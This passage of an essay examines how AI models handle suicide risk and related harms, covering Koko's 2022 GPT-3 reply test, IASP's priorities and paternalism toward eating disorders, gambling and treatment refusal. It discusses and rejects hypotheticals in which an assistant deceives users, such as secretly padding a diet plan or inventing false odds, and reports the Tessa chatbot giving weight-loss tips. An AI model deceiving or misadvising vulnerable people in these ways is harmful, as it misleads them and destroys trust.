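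The episode also makes the contrast between charities and companies less sharp. Crisis Text Line's board refused to sell its data to insurers and others who wanted it, but the nonprofit needed money and still entered a commercial arrangement that it later regretted.

For a few days in October 2022, Koko, the peer-support app that had earlier hosted a trial of crisis referrals, let users have GPT-3, an OpenAI model, draft their replies to other people's problems. Users could edit, send or reject each draft. The test reached about 4,000 people and produced 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that people rated these messages significantly higher than ones humans wrote alone, and that response times halved. But he also tweeted that the approach failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by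 a machine".

Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, that Koko had explained the feature when users signed up, and that each message carried a note that Koko Bot had helped to write it. He said he had ended the test because the messages felt sterile, and wrote that "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty" in a tweet quoted in Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*.

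Morris's accounts of the Koko test conflict on whether comfort stops working once the recipient knows a machine was involved. People sometimes cite the test as evidence that it does, and his first tweet supports that reading. But he later said that the users who gave the high ratings had seen the note. He didn't report in either account whether anyone was safer, and no ethics board reviewed the test.

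Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that software writes the replies, so Koko's problem does not arise there in the same form. It could arise when an assistant hands a user over to a "counselor", because the user needs to know whether the counselor is a person. Users also need to know if a human reviewer may read what they write.

### What suicide-prevention organizations ask of AI

The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP), which publishes media guidelines with WHO, has set up a taskforce on AI. IASP's page *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, updated in October 2026, mostly describes the taskforce's planned work: collecting research and guidance, writing policy briefs and position statements, representing poorer countries and people with lived experience, and addressing low-quality or fabricated AI-assisted research. IASP accepts that chatbots may widen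 access to support but raises concerns about safety, accountability and equity. The page does not specify when an assistant should alert a friend or call for help.

IASP was more specific in May 2026, when it co-hosted an event in Geneva during the World Health Assembly. IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) lists four shared priorities:

- a clear and properly funded handoff to a trained person, instead of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines
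- regulation of how systems work, and not only of individual prompts or pieces of content
- investment in the human services to which AI sends people
- a role for young people as partners in design and governance

The proposed handoff would require much more than New York and California do, since a companion app can satisfy either state's referral rule by displaying a hotline number. Someone would also have to pay for it. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line said that AI tools already refer people to human services, but without coordination, clinical standards or funding for the services that receive them. Four years earlier, boyd had made a similar complaint, when large technology companies sent people in crisis to Crisis Text Line and seemed to consider the traffic sufficient payment.

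If one in ten of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate contacted a crisis line, that would be 120,000 contacts a week, 1.5 times the average number of calls to 988. Most of these people would not be calling 988, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, but many other countries have much smaller services. In Geneva, Saisha M of India's Mariwala Health Initiative said that referral has limited value where no working health system can receive people. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a WHO figure that 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. For many people in these countries, a reply that only names a service may not lead to any help.

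IASP and its partners have interests of their own. Crisis Text Line would benefit from more funding for crisis services, and Saltz and Leibowicz mention a partnership between IASP and Anthropic. But the organizers kept technology companies off the panels in Geneva, according to IASP's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026).

Other professional bodies want AI to do less. In March 2026, three Irish organizations representing a total of 14,300 mental health professionals called for a ban on AI "therapy" (IACP, 2026). Tennessee, Nevada and Illinois have already restricted AI in mental health care, for example by forbidding AI systems to present themselves as qualified professionals, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). Such rules make sense for products marketed as treatment, but they don't cover what a general assistant should do when someone asking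 about a recipe says they want to die.

### What makes suicide unusual

If developers adopt some crisis norms, they will face pressure to apply them to other ways people harm themselves. Whether they should depends on why strong influence seems acceptable in suicide prevention. There are four main reasons: death is irreversible, the crisis often passes, many people are ambivalent about dying, and waiting does little harm. A short delay takes only a few days from someone who still wants to die the following week, and it lets someone who changes their mind live.

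The last feature is easy to overstate. Waiting itself may do little harm, but a police visit or an unnecessary hospital stay can do a great deal, as the results from Allegheny County suggest.

| | Suicidal crisis | Severe diet during an eating disorder | Betting one's savings | Refusing medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm irreversible? | Yes, if the person dies | Sometimes, often after months or years | The money is usually gone, but the person can recover | Often |
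| Does the wish soon pass? | Often | Rarely | The urge often does, though it may return | Usually not |
| Is the person ambivalent? | Very often | Often | Often | Sometimes |
| Does waiting cost little? | Usually | Yes for putting off a diet, no for weeks of forced treatment | Yes | Often not |

None of the other three cases has all four features. These cases also differ from suicide in what the person intends. IASP (2025), in a position statement on assisted suicide, defines suicide as "intentionally carrying out an action to kill oneself". People who diet, gamble or refuse an operation usually aren't trying to kill themselves.

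### A severe diet

If a woman who has told an assistant about her eating disorder asks it for a very restrictive diet, the assistant can openly refuse. The reason is much the same as for withholding suicide methods, and she remains free to look elsewhere. The assistant can also explain that the diet would be dangerous for her, ask whether she has been fainting, and suggest that she see a doctor soon, all of which she can reject.

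It would be different if the assistant secretly put more food in the plan than it told her. Many people with eating disorders know the contents of food extremely well, so she might discover the trick within minutes and have no reason to trust what the assistant told her next. Even if she never noticed, she would be following a plan she had not agreed to.

Contacting her family without permission is also hard to justify by analogy with suicide. An eating disorder can last for years, so there is no single short period of danger to get her through, and forced treatment can mean weeks in a hospital. The illness may well impair her judgment about food, which gives a soft paternalist some reason to intervene, but clinicians who can examine her can judge that far better than an assistant reading her messages. There are exceptions. OpenAI already alerts the parents of linked teenagers about eating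 disorders, and if she collapses or says she wants to die, the reasons for acting in an emergency apply to her too.

Bad advice is also a risk here. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, after reports that it had given weight-loss tips to people seeking help.

### A gambler about to bet savings

A man tells an assistant at midnight that he is going to bet his savings to win back what he has lost. His case resembles a suicidal crisis more closely than the other two cases do, because the urge may be gone by morning, part of him probably wants someone to stop him, and he would lose almost nothing by waiting.

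This makes a strong case for advice. The assistant can tell him that past losses do not improve his odds, suggest that he wait until tomorrow, and ask whether he wants help blocking gambling sites. It should also find out whether he is thinking of suicide, because people with gambling problems are at higher risk. In Britain it can tell him about GAMSTOP, which lets people bar themselves from licensed gambling sites for at least six months. Because they cannot cancel early, GAMSTOP is closer to a true Ulysses contract than OpenAI's Trusted Contact is.

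The harm in this case is not as final as death, so there is less to justify overruling or deceiving him. An assistant should not invent a technical fault on the betting site or give him false odds. Bringing up his children every time he says no would pressure him without adding to the argument.

The case is harder if the savings are partly his wife's, because he is then harming her too, and Mill's reason for leaving him alone no longer fully applies. But the assistant has heard only one side and cannot check who owns the money. *Tarasoff* concerned a threat to someone's life, and a company that reported financial risks to spouses would soon be involved in a huge number of ordinary marital disputes. The assistant can still tell him plainly that he is risking his wife's money as well as his own.

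### A competent adult refusing treatment

Refusing medical treatment can be fatal, but it otherwise has little in common with a suicidal crisis. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion has often held the same view for decades, and a man of 85 who declines another round of chemotherapy may have thought about it for months. Neither is likely to feel differently the next day. Forcing treatment on them would invade their bodies, and doctors who already know them can assess whether they are able to decide.

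An assistant can be useful without taking over the decision. If the 85-year-old man wrongly believes that the treatment cannot work, it should correct him, and it can help him write down questions for his doctor. It can ask whether he is refusing because of pain, cost or fear of being a burden, since a doctor might be able to help with these. If he still refuses, it can explain how to record his wishes. In England and Wales, for example, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed.

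Exaggerating his chances of survival would be wrong even if it worked, because his consent would then be based on a falsehood. Telling his daughter without permission would break his confidence without doing any good, since the doctors would still have to respect a competent refusal. If he says that he wants to die because his life is worthless, the assistant should ask about suicide too, but his answer alone does not show that he lacks the capacity to refuse chemotherapy.

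### The case against a narrow exception

Anyone who would allow strong influence only to prevent suicide has to explain why other deaths matter less. More than 720,000 people a year die by suicide, according to IASP, while WHO attributes about 2.6 million deaths a year to alcohol. Eating disorders also kill people and, like gambling problems, raise the risk of suicide. A helper who waits until someone is about to attempt suicide may have ignored years of chances to prevent it.

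The four features are also matters of degree. If a bystander may hold a man back at Mill's bridge because he would probably be grateful later, it seems arbitrary to let the same man empty his bank account at midnight when he would probably be just as grateful to be stopped. A hard paternalist would say that developers should weigh the harm against the interference in each case, and that listing special features of suicide is a way to avoid doing so.

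This objection succeeds against an assistant that says nothing until someone mentions suicide. It supports asking earlier, advising more frankly, and offering tools such as self-exclusion before things get worse. It gives much weaker support to concealment or unwanted alerts. To use those against every serious harm, a company would have to monitor a billion people for heavy drinking, smoking, dangerous sports and unwise diets, though most of them are in no danger in any given week. Many would keep these subjects to themselves, as some already do with suicide, and the assistant could not then give them even ordinary advice.

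Governments can also reduce many of these harms without interfering with individuals. For example, they can protect gamblers by limiting what bookmakers offer and how they advertise, without anyone reading the gamblers' messages. IASP's call to regulate the design of AI systems follows the same approach.

Some people who might have lived under a wider exception would still die under a narrow one. A woman with anorexia, for example, may decline every suggestion, name no trusted contact and tell only an assistant. Defenders of the narrow exception have to accept such deaths, much as Trans Lifeline accepts that some of its callers will die. Accepting them would be harder if a trial found that alerting the families of adults with eating disorders reduced deaths without making people more secretive. Researchers could test the benefit without overruling anyone by starting with adults who had agreed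 to such alerts in advance.
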